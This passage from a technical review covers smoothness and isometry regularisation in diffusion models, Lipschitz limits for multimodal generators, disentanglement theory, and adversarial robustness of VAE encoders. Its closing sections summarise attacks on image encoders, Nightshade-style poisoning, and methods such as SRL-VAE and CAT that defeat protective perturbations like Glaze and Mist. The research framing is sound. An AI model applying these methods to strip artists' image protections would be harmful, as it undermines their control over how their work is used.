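Applying such a loss first requires choosing which map to regularise. The denoiser's estimate of the clean image is closer to the finished picture, while bottleneck features suit work on changes in meaning. Hahm and colleagues expected their method to extend to large text-to-image models but did not test this. Transformer denoisers, which have replaced the U-Net in many newer systems, usually keep the same width throughout, so they have no obvious bottleneck to regularise.

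Much of the related work from 2026 concerns the image latents of latent diffusion models. *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) identifies near-isometry of the encoder as one condition for codes that a diffusion model can learn well. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) links good generation to codes that can be interpolated. In *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026), "latent smoothness" means that little of the code's energy lies in fine spatial detail, which is a property of the codes and not of any map's gain. The scale-free isometry loss is also used beyond images, for example in an autoencoder for robot designs in *LEGO* (2026). A paper may therefore report a smoother or more isometric latent space without having changed the map from noise to image.

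The form of the penalty decides what it can limit. An absolute penalty does what the two losses above do not, and charges for the size of the gain itself. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) adds the term

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Jac}}=\frac1d\,\|Jv\|^2 ,$$

where $v$ is a random vector with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and $d$ is the number of inputs. On average this equals the mean squared gain, so a single sensitive direction among thousands still contributes little. A limit on the worst case has to target the largest singular value. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, penalised the velocity field's Jacobian when its largest singular value exceeded a set target. Early in generation this left FID about where it was, but in the middle phase it clearly raised FID.

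Absolute penalties can also lead to trivial solutions. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026), on learning the motion of physical systems, warns that an arbitrary penalty on the Jacobian can push training towards solutions whose output barely changes with the input. Matching the true Jacobian would avoid this, but the true Jacobian is usually unknown. The paper's loss matches it only along the direction of motion. This leaves perpendicular directions unconstrained, and an attacker can choose one of them.

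Theory offers limited help with this kind of training. *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026) studies penalties on the $k$-th derivatives of the velocity field. It proves that the regularised problem has a unique solution at each time, and that this solution is stable under changes to the training data if $2k>D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. A penalty on the Jacobian has $k=1$, so it meets that condition only for one-dimensional data. Stability under changes to the training data is also a different property from low gain.

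The choice of time steps also matters. For Isometric Diffusion with the flat metric, extending the loss from the noisier half to all steps cut PPL from 619 to 447 but raised FID from 16.60 to 24.07. The result of Gagneux and colleagues is consistent with this, since a limit that worked in the early, noisy phase did not work in the middle phase. The loss weight needs tuning for each model. The two papers' defaults, 1 and $10^{-4}$, can't be used to compare how strongly the methods regularise, because they multiply quantities with different units. In both papers, raising the weight tenfold improved the smoothness metric but made the images worse.

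LoRA limits how far the model can move from its starting point, which seems to protect it. Training all the weights of Smooth Diffusion gave the same ISTD as LoRA with ten times the default penalty, but FID was 27.27 instead of 17.44, and the CLIP score fell to 28.86. Guo and colleagues describe fully fine-tuned models as vulnerable to collapse under the default settings.

Anyone who tracks only smoothness can easily miss over-regularisation, because ISTD and PPL keep improving as a model loses variety or detail. *Flow Mesh* (2026), which generates physical fields such as those in fluid simulations, shows the same pattern with a cruder penalty on the size of the velocity. As the penalty's weight rose, the Jacobian measured after training kept shrinking, but only a middle range of weights helped, and above that range the generated fields no longer followed the right distribution. In a text-to-image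 model, the warning signs are a rising FID and, in severe cases, a falling CLIP score. It also helps to generate many pictures from one prompt and see whether they have started to look alike. Assessing robustness would also require running power iteration on the complete sampler before and after training to see whether its largest singular value has fallen.

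## How smooth the map can be, and whether isometry separates attributes

The images a sampler has to produce limit how far training can lower its largest singular value. Some collections of images require a map that is very steep in places, and diffusion models leave less room than other generators for a gentler map.

### The data and the noise schedule fix the map

With very short steps, the deterministic sampler follows a differential equation that Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) derived in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*:

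$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,t)-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x).$$

The noise schedule determines $f$ and $g$, and $p_t$ is the probability density of the noisy images at time $t$. The gradient $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, called the *score*, points towards more probable noisy images. It equals minus the ideal noise estimate divided by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so a network that estimates the noise perfectly also gives the exact score.

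The data and the schedule determine every term in this equation, so any two networks that had learned the exact score would turn the same starting noise into the same image, whatever their architecture. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues therefore call the code of an image "uniquely identifiable", given enough data, a large enough network and accurate optimisation.

A GAN has more freedom than a diffusion model, because rotating its noise before generation changes which noise gives which image but not the overall distribution of images. A path length regulariser can therefore favour the smoothest of many equally accurate maps. A diffusion model with the exact score has only one map for each schedule, so a regulariser that changes this map moves the model away from the exact score. The isometry loss could partly avoid this if the bottleneck features became more isometric while later layers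 kept the noise estimate the same. But the PPL of Hahm and colleagues' face model fell by 30%, so its map from noise to image did change.

Perfect isometry in pixel space would prevent the model from generating images, because it would only turn Gaussian noise into more Gaussian noise. The noise has as many dimensions as the image, and a smooth scaled isometry between two such spaces can only rotate or reflect, shift, and multiply by a constant. This is consistent with the finding by Karczewski and colleagues that geodesics decode to cross-fades, since under a perfect isometry every straight path through the noise would be a geodesic. Neither smoothing method comes near this limit, and the argument does not apply to distances between bottleneck features.

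Defenders of smoothing can reply that no trained score is exact, and that the score that best fits the training data may not be the right target. A denoiser that minimised its loss perfectly on a finite training set would output an average of the training images alone. As the noise vanished, that average would converge to a single image, so the sampler would reproduce training images and jump abruptly from one to the next. This is the useless generator in Hahm and colleagues' thought experiment. A diffusion model that produces new images is already smoother than this perfect denoiser, and a little more smoothing might correct errors caused by having too few training examples.

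The evidence for such a correction is weak. Graikos and colleagues compared three ImageNet models and found that the better ones responded more strongly along their leading directions. A strong penalty also made the images worse in the ablations of both smoothing papers.

### Two modes in one dimension

A one-dimensional example shows how steep the exact map has to be. Suppose the data are single numbers, half drawn from a Gaussian centred at $-m$ and half from one centred at $+m$, both with variance 1. Paths of a differential equation cannot cross, so in one dimension the sampler preserves order, and the lowest tenth of the noise values becomes the lowest tenth of the data values. With $G$ for the sampler, $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the noise and $F$ for that of the data, this means $F(G(z))=\Phi(z)$. Differentiating gives the slope,

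$$G'(z)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p(G(z))},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise and $p$ the density of the data. By symmetry $G(0)=0$, so the slope at the boundary between the two modes is

$$G'(0)=\frac{1/\sqrt{2\pi}}{e^{-m^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}}=e^{m^2/2}.$$

| $m$ | Gain at the boundary | Gain at the centre of a mode | Samples between $-m/2$ and $m/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 3 | 90 | 1.6 | 6.7% |
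| 4 | 2,981 | 1.6 | 2.3% |

In all three cases, half of all random starting values have a gain below about 1.6, so random tests would rarely reveal the steep part. For $m=4$, moving the noise from $-0.0285$ to $0.0285$ changes the output from $-2$ to $2$. Rescaling the data to unit variance only reduces the gain from 2,981 to 723.

No other generator can reproduce these data exactly with a smaller worst-case gain. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* for any generator that feeds Gaussian noise of any dimension through a fixed function. If the data consist of two round Gaussian clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the first holds a share $\lambda$ of the data, the generator's Lipschitz constant is at least

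$$\sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{\|c_2-c_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)^2}{2}\right).$$

For equal clusters at $\pm m$ with $\sigma=1$, this is again $e^{m^2/2}$. The proof uses the surface halfway between the clusters, where the data are sparse. The noise that maps to this surface divides the noise space into two parts, and by a classical inequality, any surface that divides Gaussian noise in half passes through at least a certain amount of it. The generator can only thin that noise out to match the sparse data by stretching. Unequal clusters need less stretching. With 90% of the data in one cluster, the bound for $m=3$ falls from 90 to 40.

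If the two clusters have unit variance and lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, the exact diffusion sampler changes only the coordinate along the line that joins them. At the boundary between the clusters, its gain is $e^{m^2/2}$ along that line and 1 in every perpendicular direction, much like the uneven map with 10,000 inputs used earlier. For more complicated data, a smoother map to the same images may exist. Salmona and colleagues prove that the order-preserving map has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant in one dimension, and describe the extension to more dimensions as an open problem.

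A map that reproduces the distribution approximately can be much smoother than one that reproduces it exactly. For $m=4$, capping the slope at 100 spreads a little more probability across the gap and puts about 0.7% of samples in the wrong place. Capping it at 10 misplaces about 14%. A mild penalty may therefore remove the most extreme gains with errors that image-quality scores probably wouldn't reflect, but much stronger smoothing has to fill the gap with in-between samples or drop a mode.

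Salmona and colleagues saw both failures when they trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from this mixture. With $m=10$, where the bound is about $5\times10^{21}$, a variational autoencoder produced many values between the modes, and a GAN left the gap empty but lost parts of the modes. A GAN whose gain they limited to 1 mostly produced a single mode. The diffusion model had neither problem, although its score network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. They suggest that the whole sampler has a much larger constant because it applies the network many times, but they did not measure the sampler's constant.

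In a second experiment, on noisy copies of two handwritten digits, their diffusion model recovered the shape of both clusters but not their proportions, so its boundary was in the wrong place. Smoothing cannot correct this kind of error, because the penalty contains no information about where the boundary belongs.

Whether natural images form well-separated modes is also an open question. Salmona and colleagues suggest that face photographs may not, because ordinary generators succeed on them. This may be one reason Hahm and colleagues got their largest drop in PPL on faces.

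### Abrupt transitions in Stable Diffusion

Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, found sharp boundaries in the latent space of a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a prompt that asked only for a detailed, high-quality picture, without naming a subject, and sampled without adding fresh noise. For each of three sets of three starting noises, they generated 60,000 images from mixtures of the noises. They estimated a Fisher metric over the mixing weights from the distances between the images' CLIP features. Shortest paths were nearly straight within a region showing one kind of picture, but the metric changed abruptly at the borders between regions.

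At one border, changing the mixing weights by about $10^{-5}$ switched the picture between a mountain and a lion. If the two image latents are about as far apart as two random noise vectors, this is an effective gain of around 100,000. Magnifying the border revealed similar patterns at ever smaller scales, which Lobashev and colleagues describe as fractal.

Rounding may explain part of that pattern. They followed it down to $10^{-8}$, which they give as the limit of 16-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. If the sampler stored its noise vectors in this format, a change of $10^{-5}$ would leave most of the larger entries unchanged and move a few by a hundred times the intended amount.

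Lobashev and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant diverges at such borders, and they support this with a two-mode example of their own, with modes at $\pm1$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Under a schedule with a constant noise rate $\beta$, two nearby points at the midpoint separate at the rate

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(1+\frac{1-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

at the end of sampling, and this grows without limit as the modes narrow. It is a rate at one moment, however. The gain of the complete map follows from the order-preserving formula and is $\sigma e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$. At $\sigma=1/4$ this is 745, and it is finite for any positive width. The theory supports enormous gains between narrow modes, but infinite ones only in the limit of zero width. The experiment also used guidance, which changes the score, so it shows how a practical system behaves rather than what the exact score requires.

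Choosing a better path does little to avoid the jump, because any route from the mountain to the lion has to cross the border somewhere. Shortest paths under the estimated metric had an average length of 72.3 in CLIP feature space, compared with 73.6 for straight-line mixtures, and lengths varied by about 4 from path to path. Adding a little fresh noise during sampling did blur the borders in the CLIP measurements, since the picture that appears near a border then depends partly on chance.

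### From single steps to the whole sampler

Smooth Diffusion regularises single steps, but gains multiply across steps, so fifty steps with a gain of 1.05 each can compound to a total gain of 11.5. The gain of 2,981 in the two-mode example requires an average gain of 1.17 per step over 50 steps, or 1.008 over 1,000. Dividing the map into more, shorter steps makes each one look smoother but leaves the complete map almost unchanged.

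Guo and colleagues penalise the gain of the denoiser's estimate, which is different from the gain of a step. With $J_t$ for the Jacobian of the estimate, the Jacobian of a DDIM step is

$$k_tI+c_tJ_t,\qquad k_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad c_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-k_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

For a short step, $k_t$ is just below 1, so the first term preserves almost all of any change in $x_t$. The second term adds to the change wherever the estimate changes with $x_t$. For an ideal denoiser, $J_t$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the two terms never cancel.

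In the two-mode example, the covariance formula for the ideal denoiser gives its gain at the boundary as

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(1+m^2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big).$$

For $m=4$, the sensitivity of a single estimate is at most 6.7 at every noise level, but the complete sampler has a gain of 2,981. Measuring only single estimates would therefore suggest that the sampler is moderately sensitive.

Gains multiply fully only if the sensitive directions line up from step to step. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would hardly ever line up, and later steps may shrink what earlier steps enlarged. In the two-mode example the directions line up perfectly, because the same axis separates the modes at every noise level. Compounding is therefore likely to be strongest near a boundary between two kinds of picture. Reductions in gain also multiply, so a modest regulariser can be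 effective. Reducing the average gain per step from 1.17 to 1.10 would cut the total gain from 2,981 to 117.

### Why isometry does not pick out attributes

Hahm and colleagues also expect isometry to improve disentanglement. They assume that the bottleneck feature space has a set of perpendicular directions, each of which changes one visual attribute. A scaled isometry preserves angles, so these directions would correspond to perpendicular directions in the noise, and a step along any one of those would change one attribute. The argument also assumes that the map into feature space has an inverse, which is impossible because the noise has six times as many dimensions as the features.

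Even with both assumptions granted, isometry does not reveal which directions these are. Suppose the noise coordinate $z_1$ controls age and $z_2$ controls smiling, and replace them with

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Changing either new coordinate changes both attributes, but the new coordinates are still independent standard Gaussian variables, and the map is still a scaled isometry. In general, a rotation $Q$ of the noise turns $J$ into $JQ$ and $J^{\top}J$ into $Q^{\top}J^{\top}JQ$, which has the same eigenvalues. The isometry loss depends only on those eigenvalues, so it has the same value for the rotated coordinates as for the original ones.

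This ambiguity remains even though the sampler's map gives each image a unique starting noise. The map does not identify which direction from that noise corresponds to age, but labelled faces can supply that information.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a much more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any generator with two or more independent latent factors, another generator produces the same distribution of images from factors that thoroughly mix the original ones. The proof in Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), uses a change of variables whose Jacobian has no zero entries, so changing one original factor changes all the new ones. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two generators, so its codes must be entangled with respect to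 at least one of them. The theorem leaves open whether disentanglement is possible with suitable assumptions about the model and the data.

Local isometry can be one of those assumptions. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) prove that it suffices if the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian. Isometry narrows the possible answers to rotations of one another, and the shape of the distribution then determines which rotation is correct. For example, two independent, uniformly distributed factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle. The rotation is detectable because the coordinates are no longer independent. A round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the rotation can't be detected. Horan and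 colleagues report that a method using both conditions consistently recovered the true factors on many test surfaces, where ordinary deep autoencoders did not.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) weakens the geometric condition by requiring the effects of different factors on the image to be perpendicular but allowing them to differ in strength. It proves that, if at most one factor is Gaussian and a further technical condition holds, independent factors can be recovered up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. For maps that preserve angles, the proof is short. Any change of variables between two solutions must preserve angles and volumes, so it is a rotation and a shift, and the theory of linear mixtures then rules out the rotation unless two or more factors are Gaussian. The theorem applies only to a restricted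 class of generators, so it is compatible with the impossibility result, although the paper presents it as a challenge to that result.

Diffusion noise badly violates these conditions. The theorem of Simon and colleagues allows only one Gaussian coordinate, but all 196,608 coordinates of the starting noise for a 256-by-256 colour image are Gaussian. Both theories also describe data with a few underlying factors, whereas the noise has as many dimensions as the image. The trained maps are also still far from isometric.

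Real attributes also depend on one another, as in Simon and colleagues' example of hair length and gender. If two attributes have flat boundaries through the centre of the noise space, and $\theta$ is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those boundaries, the attributes agree in a share $1-\theta/\pi$ of all images. Two attributes that agree in 75% of faces must then have directions 45 degrees apart. Making the directions perpendicular would reduce the agreement to 50%, so the generated faces would no longer match the data. Simon and colleagues extend their theory to dependent factors, provided every combination of values can occur. Their example is a ball on a field, where the field's edges favour ordinary coordinates over distance and angle, but Gaussian noise has no edges or corners that could identify its axes.

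Other constraints on the generator can pick out axes without relying on the latent distribution. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats perpendicular effects as one of a broader family of such constraints. Another example is requiring each factor to affect only a few outputs. A rotated axis usually breaks this rule because it combines the effects of several factors. Neither of the two smoothing losses includes such a constraint.

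Too much isometry could even make attributes harder to find. Haas and colleagues found their editing directions by searching for the largest gains, but in a perfect scaled isometry every direction has the same gain, so the search could not single any out. Hahm and colleagues also chose their editing directions from the local geometry, and in their examples age and gender could be changed separately. Their method could still distinguish directions because their model's gains were far from equal.

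### What the separability scores measure

Linear separability nonetheless improved in both the pixel-space face model and the latent model. The latent model's score fell from 2.38 to 2.15 (lower is better). The logarithm of the score measures the remaining uncertainty about the 40 attributes, which fell by 36% in the pixel-space model and by 12% in the latent model.

These gains are compatible with the theory because the classifiers use labels to find each boundary. Rotating the noise also rotates the boundary, so the score can improve even if the model assigns no attribute to an axis.

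Smoothing could produce a real improvement by straightening the boundaries. Where the gain varies sharply, the set of noise vectors that give smiling faces may have a wrinkled edge, and evening out the gain may flatten it. The U-Net also helps, because simple offsets to its bottleneck features already have meaningful effects, and a more isometric map from noise to features could give the noise space some of the same structure. Here the architecture and the data provide the kind of assumption that the impossibility theorem requires.

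The score could also improve without any change in the model's geometry. Hahm and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1,000 faces, and a flat boundary can correctly divide 1,000 random points in 196,608 dimensions whatever their labels are. They don't mention separate test faces when describing the metric. If they scored the classifiers on the training faces, the result would depend heavily on the classifiers' settings and on how common each attribute was. An attribute that almost no face has leaves little to predict, so a model that generated a less varied set of faces could score better.

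An ordinary model might also separate attributes as well as a regularised one if its latent space were suitably rotated. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) points out that several effects credited to a disentangling penalty in GANs resemble those of rotating a normally trained GAN's latent space to line up with its most and least sensitive directions. It suggests comparing penalised models with ordinary ones rotated in this way. A similar test for diffusion models could involve moving each face along the direction for one attribute until a classifier detected a fixed change in that attribute, then recording how much the other 39 changed. If the regularised model disentangles attributes better, the other attributes should change less than in the original model with its directions chosen using the same labels.

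## Hardening the image encoder

Smoothing the map from noise to image leaves the encoder unchanged, and most attacks on latent diffusion models target the encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder together form a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Researchers had been attacking and defending VAEs for years before anyone built a diffusion model on one, and several of their defences began as disentangling penalties. Experiments with these penalties test the link between latent geometry and robustness more directly than the work on Smooth Diffusion or Isometric Diffusion, because the penalties act on the same map that the attacker uses.

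### Disentangling penalties under attack

For each entry of the code, a VAE's encoder produces a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The code itself is a random draw, $z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta$, where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. Training minimises, in essence,

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-\mathcal D(z)\|^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far $q(z\mid x)$, the distribution of codes for the image $x$, is from a standard Gaussian. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$, and a *$\beta$-VAE* uses a larger value to encourage disentanglement.

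Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, study an attacker who picks a target picture $x^t$ and looks for a small distortion $d$ that gives another picture the target's code:

$$\min_d\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x+d)\,\|\,q(z\mid x^t)\big)+\lambda\|d\|_2 .$$

In their example, a slightly altered photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman decodes to something close to the magazine editor Anna Wintour. They argue that such attacks work when a small change in the picture greatly changes its code, or when a small change in the code greatly changes the decoded picture. An autoencoder with almost no noise in its codes can have both faults, because it may use the codes like entries in a lookup table, with unrelated pictures side by side. Noise discourages this because, if two nearby codes could have come from the same picture, the decoder has to turn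 both into similar pictures.

They therefore tried a penalty on *total correlation*, which is zero when the entries of the code are statistically independent over the whole data set. It was meant to separate attributes. They attacked each model after training it, using 10 pairs of pictures and 50 values of $\lambda$ for each type of attack. In a further test they trained classifiers on the codes and recorded how far an attack on the VAE reduced their accuracy:

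| Model | House numbers (SVHN), before → under attack | CIFAR-10, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% → 15% | 57% → 16% |
| VAE with total-correlation penalty | 69% → 46% | 49% → 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% → 57% | 48% → 39% |

The penalty makes reconstructions worse. Willetts and colleagues designed Seatbelt-VAE to avoid this, using several layers of codes and a decoder that takes all of them as input. The penalty did not give the same robustness in a simpler design whose decoder used only the last layer. The researchers suspect this is because an attacker needed to control only that layer.

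Disentanglement seems to have contributed little. Willetts and colleagues compared the attacker's final loss with a standard disentanglement score, using models of faces and chairs with $\beta$ between 1 and 10, and found no simple relationship. They attribute the robustness to smoother, noisier codes and state that it does not generally come from better disentanglement. They also considered whether heavily penalised models resist attack only because they reconstruct every picture badly, including the attacker's target. For attacks on the code, the attacker's results got worse faster than the reconstructions did, which counts against this explanation, but the difference was much less clear for attacks on the decoded picture.

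### Noise, gain and the most sensitive direction

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, derived a formula that shows how the noise and the gain combine. They call a VAE robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the normal one. For small perturbations, the largest size $R$ that the model is sure to withstand satisfies

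$$R\ \ge\ \frac{\min_i\sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction of the *unaltered* picture falls within $r$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a number of standard deviations. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values of the mean's Jacobian. If the smallest $\sigma_i$ is 0.5, $p$ is 0.975 and the denominator is 2, the model withstands any perturbation of length up to about 0.49. Doubling all the singular values would halve this limit.

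The formula can be very conservative because it depends on the total gain. The argument requires only a limit on how far the mean code can move, which the largest singular value would provide. When the gains are evenly spread, the largest singular value is smaller than the formula's denominator by a factor of the square root of the number of code entries, which is 128 for Stable Diffusion's 16,384-entry code.

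More noise helps only up to a point. As $\sigma$ grows, the reconstructions scatter more and $p$ falls, and the guarantee disappears once $p$ drops below one half. Within that limit, Camuto and colleagues found that adding a constant to $\sigma$ enlarged the measured margin on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Raising $\beta$ also enlarged it, by increasing the noise and reducing the Jacobian. Penalising the Jacobian directly hurt the VAE's generative performance, so they left that approach out of their comparison.

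Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, built an attack from the geometry alone. They apply the pullback metric to the encoder and include the response of the noise level:

$$\hat G(x)=J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma .$$

For an infinitesimal perturbation of fixed length, the best direction of attack is the eigenvector of $\hat G$ with the largest eigenvalue. A single step along it severely changed the reconstructions of digits, clothes and faces, although the input pictures hardly changed. Across 50 models trained on each of two data sets, with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, the largest eigenvalue fell as $\beta$ rose, and an attacker had to take a longer step to do the same damage.

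Khan and Storkey also report that the eigenvalues became more even, but this is doubtful because they treat a lower entropy, $-\sum\lambda\log\lambda$, as a sign of a more even spectrum. When the eigenvalues add up to 1, a more even spectrum has a higher entropy. For example, eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. If the sum isn't fixed, the entropy also changes when all the eigenvalues shrink together. The fall in the largest eigenvalue is the more reliable result, and it matters more for the worst case.

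*Mixup* is an alternative to a large $\beta$, which blurs reconstructions. It trains the encoder to map a blend of two pictures to the same blend of their codes, and the decoder to do the reverse. The code then changes at a steady rate along the line between two training pictures, without sudden jumps. Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue on both data sets, but it constrains only directions that lead from one picture towards another.

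Lower gain in the encoder therefore makes a VAE harder to attack, whether or not its codes separate attributes. The method is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion. Rombach and colleagues gave the Gaussian penalty a very small weight to keep reconstructions sharp, so the encoder has little of the noise that protects a $\beta$-VAE. Retraining the encoder with a large $\beta$ would change the codes, so the denoiser, which learned from the old ones, would need retraining too.

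### Adversarial training with the clean codes held in place

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, avoid this by fine-tuning the existing encoder and penalising any change in how it encodes clean pictures. They call the result SRL-VAE. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a clean picture $x$ and run ten steps of PGD against the encoder in its current state, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The attack tries to make the decoded picture as different from $x$ as possible:

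$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \|\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x+\delta))-x\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x+\delta)),x\big).$$

2. Encode and decode the perturbed picture, and compute the same two errors against the *clean* picture.
3. Encode the clean picture with the current encoder and with a frozen copy of the original, and compute the *originality loss*

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{orig}}=\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{orig}}\|^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2_{\mathrm{orig}}\|^2 .$$

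4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the errors from part 2 plus $\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{orig}}$, with $\alpha=0.01$.

The decoder stays frozen during training. If it could adapt, it and the encoder might shift to new codes that reconstruct pictures well but that the existing denoiser can't use. With the decoder fixed, the encoder has to give a perturbed picture a code that decodes to the clean picture, and the clean picture's original code is the obvious candidate. Unlike the smoothing losses for the map from noise to image, this training repeatedly searches for the worst perturbation of a realistic size and penalises the damage it does. It also takes little compute. Lee and colleagues ran 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures in about seven hours on four graphics cards.

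The test of the encoder used Stable Diffusion 1.5, at a strength of 0.5, to edit 100 ImageNet pictures protected by each of three tools. The scores compare these edits with edits of the unprotected pictures. CLIP similarity measures how alike two pictures are in content.

| Protection | Limit | FID, original encoder → SRL-VAE | CLIP similarity, original encoder → SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder version) | 16/255 | 221.1 → 68.42 | 0.72 → 0.88 |
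| Mist | 8/255 | 146.1 → 60.50 | 0.79 → 0.89 |
| Glaze | Strongest setting | 86.40 → 57.32 | 0.84 → 0.91 |

The encoder removed most of the effect of PhotoGuard's perturbations, even though they were twice as large as any used in its training. It is harder to tell how much of the effect remains. FID tends to be too high when computed from only 100 images, and the three scores for SRL-VAE are close together although the original scores were far apart. Much of the remaining 57 to 68 points may therefore come from the small sample, or from the way any slight change to an image alters the edit. A comparison with harmless random noise would have helped to settle this.

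In the Nightshade test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, some of them poisoned so that, for example, a request for a cake would produce a car. They averaged the results over eight such pairs of concepts. With the original encoder, the attack often succeeded even when few pictures were poisoned. With SRL-VAE, the success rate stayed low, even for clearly visible perturbations of up to 15/255. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the CLIP score between the picture and its prompt fell below 0.25, so a spoiled picture of a cake would count as well as a good picture of a car.

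Lee and colleagues claim that their adversarial training improves quality on clean data, although the usual worry is that such training reduces it. The next table gives scores for reconstructing 5,000 clean COCO photographs and, in the last column, pictures with PhotoGuard perturbations. PSNR measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better.

| Encoder | PSNR, clean | LPIPS, clean | FID, clean | FID, PhotoGuard |
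|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 | 0.14 | 8.79 | 109.5 |
| SRL-VAE, $\alpha=0.1$ | – | – | – | 75.85 |
| SRL-VAE, $\alpha=0.01$ (default) | 24.46 | 0.15 | 7.92 | 28.47 |
| SRL-VAE, $\alpha=0.001$ | – | – | – | 19.90 |
| No originality loss | 26.55 | 0.23 | 15.46 | – |

At the default setting, clean pictures scored slightly better on PSNR and FID and slightly worse on LPIPS, and ImageNet showed the same pattern. But the last row suggests that there is still a trade-off between robustness and the quality of clean pictures. Without the originality loss, pixel accuracy rose sharply while LPIPS and FID got much worse, which is typical of blurring. Weakening that loss makes the encoder more robust, but removing it degrades clean pictures, so the default is a compromise. The gain in PSNR may also come from further training on pixel error rather than from the perturbations. The comparison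 doesn't test this by fine-tuning the encoder for as long on clean pictures alone.

Lee and colleagues also trained new transformer denoisers on codes from each encoder. After ten passes through ImageNet, the FID was 91.54 with the original and 91.27 with SRL-VAE. Both models were still early in training, so the similar scores show only that the new codes did no obvious harm. The researchers also illustrate the smoother latent space with three kinds of plot. Two use random directions or Gaussian noise, which can easily miss the directions an attacker would choose. The third uses pictures altered by PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. Their codes look smoother with SRL-VAE, but the plot includes no measurements and adds little to the editing results.

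### Adapting the autoencoder to pictures that are already protected

In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the same weakness but aim to show that protective perturbations fail against someone who adapts the autoencoder before fine-tuning a model on protected pictures.

Peng and colleagues first measured how far nine protections, most limited to 16/255, move a picture's code. Each moved it further than random noise held to the same limit. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on a single picture until it memorised it, and checked how closely the generated code matched the one it had learned from. The model reproduced the distorted codes of protected pictures about as accurately as the codes of clean ones. Yang and colleagues had already found that a model can learn from altered codes, but they limited the changes to 16/255. Peng and colleagues' test is more realistic because it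 uses the distorted codes that pixel attacks produce, but they report it for only one photograph.

If the denoiser learns whatever code it receives, correcting the code should be enough to defeat the protection. CAT stands for *contrastive adversarial training*, but the loss is a plain reconstruction error on the protected picture $x_a$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CAT}}=\mathbb E\,\|\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x_a))-x_a\|^2 .$$

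Peng and colleagues train low-rank adapters of the kind used in Smooth Diffusion and leave the original weights frozen. The loss has no contrasting pairs, and the training does not search for new perturbations as Mądry and colleagues' method does. It also needs no clean copy, because the protected picture looks almost the same as the clean one, and a code that decodes to it correctly must therefore be close to the clean picture's code. After 1,000 steps, Peng and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected codes.

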